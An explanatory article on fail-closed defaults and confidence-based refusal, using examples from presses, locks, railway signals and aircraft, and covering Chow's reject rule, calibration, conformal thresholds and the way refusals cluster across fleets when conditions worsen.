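# Confidence-based refusal and fail-closed defaults in safety-critical AI: when stopping is itself a hazard

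## What a safe stop is, and when there is none

In confidence-based refusal, an AI system declines to act when its confidence in its answer falls below a set level, called the confidence threshold. This is one of the fail-closed defaults, an older family of engineering rules under which a device blocks an action or stops when it detects a fault or uncertainty. The reasoning behind both is that doing nothing is better than doing the wrong thing. This depends on what happens around the machine after it stops. Stopping usually makes a metal press safe, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it can land.

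A power press shapes metal by driving a heavy slide down onto a die. OSHA's *Mechanical Power Presses » Mechanical Part Revolution*, a guide from the US workplace safety regulator, describes a type whose clutch can disengage at any point in the stroke. On most of these presses, compressed air engages the clutch and releases the brake, so venting the air halts the slide. For some uses of such presses, the North Carolina Department of Labor's *Subpart O* requires controls that can still stop the press normally after an internal failure and that block the next stroke until someone corrects the failure. Stopping the slide interrupts production, but a worker with a hand near the die is safe while it stands still. A press with a full-revolution clutch, however, must finish its stroke once tripped, and OSHA's *Mechanical Power Presses » Mechanical Full Revolution* treats that inability to stop as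 a hazard.

An aircraft in flight has no safe stop like the halted slide. If its flight control computers shut down, it still has speed and height, and it still needs steering. Its designers therefore have to keep at least minimal control running through a failure, which is much more expensive than building a brake.

### Terms for failure

A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm. The safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, place hazards in a system's environment, not in its mechanism, so safety can be discussed only for a mechanism together with its surroundings. They point out that this is why the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself. They also warn that complex systems often fail because someone drew the boundary of "the system" too narrowly, around the equipment or the algorithm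 alone.

A safe state is a condition a system can stay in without causing harm, such as a train standing at a red signal. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. This definition allows some risk, so someone must judge how much to accept. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes that judgement as one for engineers, companies, regulators and the public to make together, with results that vary by setting. For example, a commercial airliner and the same aircraft in military service need not meet the same level of safety.

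Fail-closed and fail-open describe what equipment does when there is a fault or doubt. A fail-closed system blocks the action or stops, while a fail-open system lets the action or service continue. Fail-safe describes the result of a given fault, in which the system stops performing its function and reaches a safe state. A fail-closed design is therefore fail-safe only if blocking the action or stopping leads to a safe state. A fail-operational system keeps performing the needed function after the fault. Degraded mode is a planned, reduced service for when full service is not possible, such as the limp-home mode that lets a car with an engine fault finish its trip slowly.

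Stolte and colleagues found some twenty publications on automated driving that used terms such as fail-safe and fail-operational without defining them, and they propose a short procedure for telling these behaviours apart. Let *f* be the set of faults present at one time. The system's operability *o(f)* is 1 if it is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state without providing its function, and −1 otherwise. The system is fail-safe if *o(f)* = 0 and fail-unsafe if *o(f)* = −1. If *o(f)* = 1, the system is fail-operational when its available performance is at least the nominal performance of a fault-free system, and degraded when it is lower. Each label therefore applies to a system under a particular set of faults, and a single combination that nobody considered can make it false to call the whole system fail-safe.

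In their example of electronic steering, two motors push the same steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism stops it from exerting any torque. That is a fail-safe response for motor A, but whether the car is safe depends on motor B. If B alone can supply the full torque that the design calls for, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B supplies less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is in a degraded mode. Without motor B, the same response would leave a moving car without steering.

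An automated vehicle that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stopped, stable state. Stolte and colleagues note that automotive standards differ on whether this is the same as a safe state, and they conclude that it need not be. After a vehicle's safety mechanisms bring it to that condition, the remaining risk may still be above the accepted level. Even a vehicle that has pulled over may force other road users to adapt to it.

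### A door in a fire

Two reasonable aims can require opposite behaviour from the same device, as with electric door locks. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US medical research agency NIH, defines a fail-safe lock as one that unlocks when the power fails and a fail-secure lock as one that stays locked. The fail-safe lock is therefore fail-open, and the fail-secure lock is fail-closed.

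Someone who flees a fire into a stairwell and meets smoke needs to get back in on another floor, even if the fire has cut the power. The Construction Specifier's *Fail safe vs. fail secure* therefore recommends fail-safe locks, which unlock when the power fails, on stairwell doors that must allow re-entry. NIH wants fail-secure locks, which stay locked, on doors to hazardous areas, including animal research and biocontainment facilities, where a power cut should not let just anyone in. Both names refer to the outer side of the door, and most locks of either kind let people leave freely, so the choice mainly affects who can get in.

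Some doors have to satisfy both aims. A fire door must stay latched to hold back the fire, so NIH specifies fail-secure electric strikes for fire-rated doors (the strike is the part in the frame that catches the latch). A fail-safe strike would release the latch when the power failed, leaving the door free to swing. An electric lockset meets both aims because it can unlock without unlatching. When it loses power, the handle becomes free to turn, but the latch stays in the frame until somebody turns the handle.

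### Where the fail-closed default came from

In 1870 the American inventor William Robinson installed an automatic railway signal at Kinzua, Pennsylvania. The wheels of a train pressed a lever, which closed an electric circuit and set the signal to danger, and a second lever further along the track set it back to "all clear". The signal worked well, but Robinson looked for weaknesses and found several. The American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922) reprints his account. If a train broke in two, the front part cleared the signal while the rear part was still standing on the track. A train that entered from a siding never pressed the first lever. If a wire broke or the battery died, the signal showed "all clear" to every train.

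Robinson's solution, patented in 1872, used current to hold the signal at safety and gravity to pull it to danger. A battery at one end of a section of track sends current through the rails to a relay at the other end. While the relay has current, the signal shows safety. The wheels and axles of any train in the section short-circuit the relay, and a counterweight moves the signal to danger. A dead battery also sends the signal to danger. In a circular of September 1872, Robinson told railway companies that battery failure "cannot possibly be productive of disastrous results to the train". Szacsvay (2023), in *Dr William Robinson's Enduring Contribution to Railway Safety and Productivity*, calls the system the original expression of fail-safe design.

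The promise rests on the assumption that a halted train is safe and that delay is the only harm. On a railway this is nearly true, partly because Robinson made it so. A train standing on the line is an obstacle, as his example of the broken train shows, but it is safe there because its wheels keep the signal behind it at danger.

Computer security uses the same default for a different reason. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles, crediting a suggestion E. Glaser had made ten years earlier. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless some rule permits it. (Here "fail-safe" means locked, the reverse of its meaning for door locks.) In the section *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, they argue that an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out someone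 who should get in, which people soon notice, while an error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let in someone who should be kept out, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

So Saltzer and Schroeder assumed that a wrongful refusal would be short, because somebody would find and fix it. They still recognized that refusal can do harm, and listed "unauthorized denial of use" as one of three kinds of security violation, alongside the improper release and alteration of information.

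Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that the principle also tacitly assumes a system whose purpose is to let people use information. In such a system, a user whose request fails still has whatever access she had before and is not harmed. This assumption doesn't hold for software that controls physical things. Massacci's example is a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland, whose internet connection attackers had flooded with traffic. The heating controllers rebooted to restore the connection, failed, and rebooted again, in a loop that eventually shut down the heating. The residents had a freezing week before someone disconnected the system by hand and put it behind a firewall.

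Massacci also notes that a US government catalogue of security measures for control systems requires each organisation to choose between failing open and failing closed, but gives no method for choosing.

### Four tests of a safe stop

Four questions help determine whether a system has a safe stop. The most basic is whether the physical process stops when the controller does. A press stops, but the Finnish flats kept losing heat while the control software restarted.

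It also matters whether someone else depends on the service. Motor A can go limp because another motor is steering, but a component that other parts or people rely on passes its failure to them. When somebody does depend on the service, a fallback must take over when the system stops. It has to notice the stop, understand the situation and act before the unattended process starts to cause harm. That leaves hours when a house loses heating control, but no more than a moment when a car loses steering at motorway speed.

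Finally, units that run the same software or share a network can all stop at once for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A fallback that can handle one stopped unit may be useless for a thousand. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, in which a faulty update disabled computers around the world, as a reason to count update delivery among an AI service's risks.

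Four systems fare very differently under these questions:

| System | Does the physical process stop too? | Does someone else depend on it? | Can a fallback take over in time? | Can many units stop at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for general questions | There is none | Usually not for anything urgent | Usually: the user can look elsewhere | Yes, in an outage at the provider |
| Robotaxi | The car stops; the traffic does not | Passengers and other road users | Only if remote staff or a recovery crew respond quickly | Yes, through shared software or a shared network |
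| Ventilator | No: the patient still needs air | The patient, completely | Only if trained staff are close by | Yes, through a power failure or a shared software fault |
| Grid controller | No: generation and demand continue | Everyone connected | For slow adjustments, often; for fast ones, no | Yes, where sites share software or data |

The chatbot is roughly the case Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, since a refused user is where she was before she typed the question. But whether stopping is safe depends on how the model is used. When the same model sorts emergency calls, callers depend on it and there is very little time for a fallback.

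Like the press, a robotaxi can brake to a halt. But it stops where other people are moving and has no driver who could take over, so the safety of the stop depends on where the car is and how soon somebody moves it. Stopped robotaxis have blocked traffic.

For the ventilator and the grid controller, stopping the AI component is different from stopping the function it serves. If a learned model only recommends settings, it can refuse while the ventilator keeps breathing for the patient at the last settings a clinician approved. Those settings may stop suiting the patient after a while, so even this refusal has a time limit. A grid controller that freezes its last instructions has the same problem sooner, because demand keeps changing. Neither function can stop safely, so each must be fail-operational or have a degraded mode. The AI component may fail closed only while something else performs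 the function.

### Two errors

A system that decides whether to proceed can err by acting when it should stop or by stopping when it should act. The case for building refusal into AI systems starts from the first error. The National Academies contrasts an error rate of 5 percent, an excellent result on a well-known image recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers expect of critical subsystems. It adds that nobody can trust a learned model on inputs unlike its training data, and that current methods have difficulty recognising such inputs. Refusal is a natural safeguard, but for a given model, a stricter confidence threshold reduces wrong actions and increases needless stops.

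Safeguards also create hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system added to an aircraft's electronics bay. Engineers must then consider what happens when that system fails. An automatic stop needs the same analysis but may not get it, because needless stops are often harder to notice than wrong actions. In the 1975 argument, needless refusals were easier to notice, because a user locked out of a file would soon report it. But a patient may never learn that an AI system declined to read their scan, and the delay may look like an ordinary queue.

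Both errors can occur in a single event. In March 2019 a faulty sensor caused the anti-stall software on an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down. The pilots tried to pull up at 05:43:11, and nine seconds later the software put the aircraft into its final dive. Massacci describes this as a denied request for control, the fail-closed default at its worst. The comparison is loose, because the software was not checking permissions. It acted on false data when it should have stopped, and so kept control from the pilots, who needed it. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the 737 MAX crashes to the developers' earlier failure to deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. The aircraft had no safe state to stop in, but the anti-stall function could have stopped safely by switching off early enough for the pilots to fly the aircraft themselves.

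## How a confidence threshold decides when an AI system refuses

The anti-stall software on the 737 MAX had no adequate test for when to switch itself off. Many AI systems test for this by comparing their confidence score for each case with a threshold that someone set in advance.

A hospital system might sort chest scans into pneumonia, fluid on the lungs, and clear. For each scan, the model computes raw scores, say 3.0 for pneumonia, 1.4 for fluid and 0 for clear. A standard formula called softmax turns these into numbers that add up to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, which gives 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. The largest, called the top-class probability, is the confidence score. If it is above the threshold, the system files the scan under pneumonia. Otherwise the system refuses and sends the scan to a radiologist, as it would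 here with a threshold of 0.95.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to refuse. A case may be ambiguous, because the labels overlap or the model is too simple for the pattern it has to learn. Or it may be novel, differing from the training data, perhaps because a sensor broke. The top-class probability can reveal ambiguity but is a poor guide to novelty. Softmax divides all the probability among the model's existing labels, so a model that labels chest scans as pneumonia, fluid or clear would also give a knee scan one of those labels, possibly with a high score. Some systems therefore use a separate filter to reject unfamiliar inputs before they reach the model.

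### Calibration

A score of 0.80 works as a probability only if the model is right about 80 percent of the time when it gives that score. A model is calibrated if this holds at every score. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups cases by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, and takes an average of the gaps weighted by group size. To be useful for choosing what to refuse, scores must also rank right answers above wrong ones, which a low calibration error does not guarantee. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that gives every answer a score equal to its overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero, but its right and wrong answers all get the same score.

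A model can overestimate its chances of success and still rank problems better than chance. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least an even chance of settling. After they removed faulty and already solved entries, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability of success was 0.617, but it solved only nine, a rate of 0.103. A threshold of 0.80 would have let nine problems through, of which the model solved three, although its stated probabilities implied seven or eight successes. Solved problems had higher stated probabilities than unsolved ones in about 71 percent of comparisons, against 50 percent for random scores.

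Engineers can often correct this kind of overconfidence by recalibration, which replaces each raw score with the success rate observed at that score on cases with known answers. For the conjectures, 0.825 would become 0.375, although that figure is based on only eight problems.

### Where scores come from

The top-class probability requires no extra computation, since the model already produces it. An ensemble requires more, because engineers train several models, on different samples of the data or from different random starting points, and average their probabilities. If three models give the highest probability to pneumonia and two give it to fluid, the disagreement lowers the average for pneumonia, and the system is more likely to refuse. But models that learned from the same data can make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

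Developers often measure a language model's confidence by how much its repeated answers agree. The formula in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) is the share of samples that give the most common answer, so eight matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.8. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement had roughly twice the resolution (the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones) of the confidence that models state in words, but took about ten times as much computation.

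Agreement between samples is a coarse measure of confidence when there are few samples. *SCOPE* (2026) tested it on language models that judge which of two answers is better, with five samples per question. Five votes on two options can only split 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0, so the confidence is always 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, and thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95 both require a unanimous vote. In five of six test settings, these scores were no better than chance at ranking correct judgements above incorrect ones.

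The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models this way on 200 multiple-choice questions, using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence every time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stated a confidence either near 25 percent or between 80 and 100 percent for nearly all its answers, so raising the refusal threshold from 40 to 75 percent would hardly change which questions it refuses.

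It is not yet clear which of these methods works best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that on 50 hard science questions, agreement tracked correctness best, while stated confidence left fewer errors among the accepted answers. With so few questions, chance could explain both leads, and none of the scores was reliable enough to decide refusals on its own.

### Chow's rule

Even a perfectly calibrated 0.80 does not settle whether to act, because that depends on what a wrong action and a refusal cost. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for trading one against the other. Let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is right, *E* the cost of a wrong action and *S* the cost of a refusal, and let a right action cost nothing. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*E*. Refusing costs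 *S*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*E* < *S*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *S*/*E*.

Suppose a mislabelled scan counts as a loss of 100 and a refusal as a loss of 5, mostly in radiologists' time. The threshold is then 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. For the scan with a probability of 0.80, acting has an expected loss of 0.20 × 100 = 20 and refusing has a loss of 5, so the system should refuse.

Now suppose a flu epidemic fills the hospital. A refused scan may lie unread overnight while the patient goes untreated, so *S* rises to 40 and the threshold drops to 1 − 40/100 = 0.60. Acting on the same scan still has an expected harm of 20, but refusing it has an expected harm of 40. The system should therefore act, but a system with its threshold fixed at 0.95 will refuse, doubling the expected harm.

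An emergency does not always favour acting, though, because a wrong label may do more harm if the patients are also sicker. With *S* at 40 and *E* at 200, the threshold is 0.80, and acting on the scan has the same expected harm as refusing. If *E* rises to 800, the threshold returns to 0.95. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *S* to *E*, and once a refusal is as harmful as an error, the system should always act.

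To apply the rule, the system needs only to determine which side of the threshold a case is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes. If a refusal is considered a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.80, and it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But this helps only while the threshold stays fixed. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.60 makes the system depend on a range of scores whose accuracy nobody had to check before. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each label.

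### What a refusal costs

*S* is usually harder to estimate than *E*, because it depends on events outside the model. It has three main parts: the delay, the harm from going without the service in the meantime, and the errors of the fallback that takes over. Call the cost of delay *D* and the harm from lost service *H*, and let *r* be the probability that the fallback gets a refused case right. If its mistakes cost as much as the system's own, then

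*S* = *D* + *H* + (1 − *r*)*E*,

and Chow's rule becomes *p* > *r* − (*D* + *H*)/*E*. In other words, the system need not be as reliable as the fallback to be worth using. It can fall short by a margin that grows with the cost of handing the case over.

On a quiet day, a radiologist might read 97 percent of the refused scans correctly, so the error part of *S* is 3. Adding 1 for delay and 1 for lost service makes *S* 5. In the epidemic, a tired radiologist might read 85 percent correctly, so the error part is 15. Adding 10 for delay and 15 for lost service makes *S* 40. These are the two values used above, and the radiologist's extra errors account for about a third of the increase. The hospital would have to measure *r* on refused scans, because they are harder than average. *D* would grow with the number of scans waiting.

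*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) similarly treats the threshold for refusal by language models as the value of the fallback. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of refusal as *c(x)*, which can differ for each case *x*, so an urgent scan can have a lower threshold than a routine one.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, could apply Chow's rule when the prompt included the threshold. The prompt offered partial credit for declining to answer. With 75 percent credit, for example, answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being correct is above 0.75. The models refused more often as the credit rose, but at 75 and 90 percent, each scored worse than if it had refused every question.

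Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, barely responded to the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the refusal rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the refusal rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should produce more refusals. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers, they scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule.

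Ordinary code outside the model compares the confidence score with the threshold the same way every time, so raising the threshold can never lead to more answers. In Moon's tests, such an external threshold, applied to recalibrated scores, clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 0.5, but its advantage at 0.75 was uncertain. Training a model to refuse is another option, but *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent gains come largely from better answers rather than better choices of what to refuse.

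### Coverage and selective risk

Engineers describe a threshold's effect by its coverage, the share of cases on which the system acts, and its selective risk, the error rate among those cases. In an invented set of 1,000 scans with calibrated scores, 400 score 0.99, 300 score 0.90, 200 score 0.80 and 100 score 0.50. If the system acted on all of them, it would make 4, 30, 40 and 50 errors in the four groups. An error again carries a penalty of 100.

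| Threshold | Scans acted on | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost if *S* = 5 | Total cost if *S* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 4 | 40% | 1.0% | 3,400 | 24,400 |
| 0.85 | 700 | 34 | 70% | 4.9% | 4,900 | 15,400 |
| 0.60 | 900 | 74 | 90% | 8.2% | 7,900 | 11,400 |
| None | 1,000 | 124 | 100% | 12.4% | 12,400 | 12,400 |

The threshold with the lowest expected loss is 0.95 on the quiet day and 0.60 in the epidemic, which matches Chow's rule. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

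A score that ranks cases better lowers the curve without changing the model's answers. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, looked for the best possible ranking using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on deciding between two hypotheses, which here are that the model is right and that it is wrong. The best score is then a likelihood ratio, which is how common inputs like this one are among the cases the model gets right, divided by how common they are among those it gets wrong. The top-class probability ranks cases in the same order if it is calibrated, but in modern neural networks it often is not.

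Heng and Soh approximate the ratio by checking whether a new image lies closer, in the model's internal representation, to training images the model classified correctly or to those it got wrong. Their best confidence score for CLIP, a model that matches images to text labels, combines this comparison with the gap between the two highest raw scores (1.6 for the scan above). Averaged over seven image test sets, it reduced AURC to 5.01 percent, from 8.43 percent with the top-class probability. Most of the improvement came from the gap, an earlier idea that reached 5.67 percent alone. In a test on Amazon reviews, AURC fell only from 12.2 to 11.9 percent.

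### Targets that give refusal no price

Organisations may find it easier to set a target for selective risk than to estimate the harm done by refusals. But selective risk leaves out refused cases, which count neither as errors nor as cases acted on. A hospital that required a selective risk of at most 1 percent could use the 0.95 threshold in the table, but a system that labelled one easy scan correctly and refused the other 999 would also meet the target.

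A more sensible approach is to set the threshold for the highest coverage that meets the risk target. Another is to fix the coverage and minimize the risk. To act on 90 percent of cases, for instance, an engineer can put the threshold at the tenth percentile of the scores on held-out data, following Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) explain in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that both approaches are appealing because the harms from errors and refusals may be measured in different units, such as missed diagnoses and hours of delay.

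They also prove that these two approaches and Chow's lead to the same kind of rule, a cut-off on the expected cost of an error. So with calibrated scores, every threshold implies how bad a refusal is relative to an error, even if nobody specified that ratio. A threshold of 0.95 treats a refusal as 5 percent as bad as an error. A hospital that kept its 1 percent target during the epidemic would keep using that ratio, and the total cost in the table would be 24,400 instead of 11,400. The threshold with the lower total cost would miss the target, with a selective risk of 8.2 percent.

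*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) assumes that a system checking scientific claims loses nothing by abstaining. If *S* is 0, Chow's threshold is 1, and without a separate coverage requirement the system would refuse every case it was not certain about.

Tests that count only right answers score a refusal the same as an error, so the threshold is 0 and a model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer 4,326 factual questions twice and refuse when its two answers disagreed. This lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61. When they deducted a point for each error, the same change raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52.

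### Certified thresholds

An error rate measured on past cases may be low by luck. Certified thresholds account for this by using a calibration set of cases with known answers that the system was not trained on.

Conformal risk control is one method for setting the threshold. An engineer chooses a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, such as 1 for a wrong action and 0 for anything else. For each candidate threshold, the engineer adds up the losses on the *n* calibration cases, adds 1, and divides by *n* + 1. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next case. The method picks the least strict threshold at which this figure is no higher than the target loss. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, states the guarantee that the expected loss on the next case stays within the target.

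If the 1,000 scans above are the calibration set and the target is 8 percent, the 0.60 threshold passes, because (74 + 1)/1,001 is about 7.5 percent. But this figure counts errors as a share of all scans, including refused ones. Among the scans the system acts on, the error rate is 8.2 percent, above the target. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can lead to a worse threshold.

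A stricter threshold can raise selective risk by removing right answers while keeping a wrong one, so the method doesn't apply to selective risk directly. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to such losses, as long as adding or removing a single case changes the risk of the chosen threshold very little.

Learn-then-Test, as described in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), starts from the hypothesis that a threshold's risk is above the target and accepts the threshold only if the data reject that hypothesis. It also corrects for the number of thresholds tried, because if 200 are tested, one could easily pass by luck. The risk then stays within the target with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a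 similar procedure for selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted answers. It computes an upper confidence bound on that rate at each threshold. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the target, it picks the one that accepts the most answers.

Such bounds need a lot of data. At the 0.95 threshold, the invented system made 4 errors in 400 actions, an observed rate of 1 percent, but at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as high as about 2.3 percent. To certify an error rate of at most 1 percent for a single threshold, an engineer would need about 300 actions without an error. Certifying the rate of one in a billion that engineers expect of critical subsystems would take about three billion error-free actions.

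All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Conformal risk control requires all these cases to be exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that does not depend on their order. The next case is then no more likely to be hard than any case in the calibration set. Refusal can break this condition, because accepted cases are not a random sample of all cases. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) restores the condition with a selection rule that treats calibration cases and new cases alike.

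Whatever selection rule is used, a threshold's certificate does not cover cases that differ from those it was certified on. If the hospital certified its threshold on last summer's scans, the certificate would not cover a winter ward full of sicker patients. A change of quiz questions was enough to make Moon's external threshold do worse at 0.75 than the "I abstain" prompt.

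## Why refusals cluster when conditions get worse

In ordinary conditions, an AI system refuses different cases for unrelated reasons. One scan is blurred because the patient moved, and another shows a rare disease. Refusals therefore arrive at a fairly steady rate that an operator can plan for. A storm, a power cut or a faulty update to a hospital's scanners changes the inputs of many units at once. If those units run the same model with the same threshold, their confidence drops together, as happened to robotaxis across San Francisco when a blackout turned off traffic lights in December 2025.

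A modest drop in confidence can cause a large rise in refusals. Suppose confidence scores follow a bell curve and the system refuses any case that scores below a fixed threshold, normally 1 percent of cases. If an event lowers every score by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread), the refusal rate rises to 9 percent. A drop of two standard deviations raises it to 37 percent, and a drop of three to 75 percent. The rate rises this fast because most scores lie near the middle of the curve, and larger drops move more of them below the threshold.

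### A thousand robots

If 1,000 delivery robots each refuse to continue 1 percent of the time, independently of one another, an average of 10 are stopped at any given moment, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1. More than 20 are stopped only about 0.15 percent of the time, so a team that can help 20 robots at once is almost always large enough. The chance that 30 or more are stopped at any given moment is about one in five million.

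In a second fleet, the robots share a trigger. Storms cover the city 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and during a storm each robot refuses with a probability of 0.9. To keep the overall rate at 1 percent, each robot must refuse about 0.55 percent of the time in fair weather. The average number of robots at a standstill is still about 10 (0.005 × 900 + 0.995 × 5.5), but five or six are stopped in fair weather and 900 in a storm, when the team of 20 would leave 880 waiting. In a fair-weather trial, this fleet would look almost twice as reliable as the first.

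The average over time also understates how many other robots are stopped when a typical customer is refused. In the second fleet, 45 percent of refusals happen during storms, so when a robot refuses, an average of about 400 others are also stopped, compared with 10 in the independent fleet.

Even a weak link between units matters when there are many of them. If *N* units each refuse with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two is *ρ*, the variance of the number refusing is

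*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

For 1,000 robots, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 10.4. In the storm example, the correlation is about 0.4 and the standard deviation is 63. Process-plant engineers have formulas for such common-cause failures, but any formula needs data on the shared events, and such data are scarce. A year of logs from the robots might hold millions of decisions but only eleven four-hour storms, so the sample size for estimating the peak is closer to eleven.

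### From no refusals to nearly all

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured how far refusal rates can move. It compared 12 methods for predicting a quantity, such as a power plant's output, as an interval that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. The methods were tested on seven public datasets at three levels of distribution shift. At the first level, the test cases came from the same conditions as the training data. At the mild level, the test cases leaned towards one end of the range, such as hotter days, but still overlapped with the training data. At the severe level, they lay beyond the training data or came from a new situation.

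Only one of the 12 methods, weighted conformalised quantile regression, can refuse. It sets its interval using past cases with known answers, and gives more weight to those that resemble the new case. If too few resemble it, the interval becomes infinitely wide, which counts as a refusal.

| Prediction | Severe shift | Refused, no shift | Refused, mild shift | Refused, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
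| Strength of concrete | Concrete older than 28 days | 1% | 26% | 97% |
| Heating load of a building | More glazing than in any training design | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| Output of a power plant | The hottest quarter of hours | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Water resistance of a yacht | Higher speeds | 31% | 76% | 100% |
| Wear in a ship's gas turbine | Higher speeds | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Remaining life of a jet engine | A new kind of fault | 0% | 1% | 37% |
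| Carbon monoxide, from a cheap sensor | The sensor's first winter | 0% | 0% | 68% |

At the power plant, the method refused no cases when there was no shift or only mild shift, but it refused 95 percent under severe shift. The operator would not have discovered this from an ordinary test or a gentle stress test, and needs the forecast most in a heatwave.

Most of these refusals were justified. For the first five datasets in the table, the severe cases lie entirely outside the training range, so no method that learns only from the old data can guarantee its intervals there. Better estimates of resemblance would not have let the method answer more often, because there were too few relevant past cases. When the researchers supplied the exact weights for the mild shift, on the six datasets where they could calculate them, the method refused 28 percent of cases instead of 26.

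Under severe shift, the 11 methods that always answer instead gave intervals that contained the true value only 40 to 75 percent of the time on average, depending on the method. On the heating data, a model built from decision trees predicted 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre for buildings with 40 percent glazing, the same value it had learned for 25 percent glazing. The true average was 25.4, and only 2 percent of the model's intervals contained the true value. Beyond the training range, such a model repeats its nearest learned answer without widening the interval.

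Refusing nearly every case did not always make the remaining answers reliable. For concrete, the method that can refuse answered about 3 percent of the severe cases, and only 67 percent of those intervals contained the true strength. The 67 percent figure is rough because it is based on about eight cases per run, but it is far below 95 percent.

Lawal and colleagues also measured the error caused by treating related data as independent. On the jet engine data, they calibrated one method on measurements from engines the model had trained on, rather than from engines it had never seen. For new engines with the same kind of fault, the share of intervals containing the true value fell from 96 to 90 percent. Robot decisions made during a single storm are also related, so a threshold calibrated on thousands of them could fail in the next storm.

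### When the score gets worse too

So far, the robots have at least refused the right cases. But distribution shift can also make the confidence score worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a system with an ideal one that has the same accuracy but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The invented hospital system from the previous section labelled 876 of 1,000 scans correctly. With a perfect ranking, it would have made 24 errors when acting on 900 scans. It made 74, so its selective risk was about 5.6 percentage points above the ideal. Recalibration cannot close this gap if it changes the scores but not their order.

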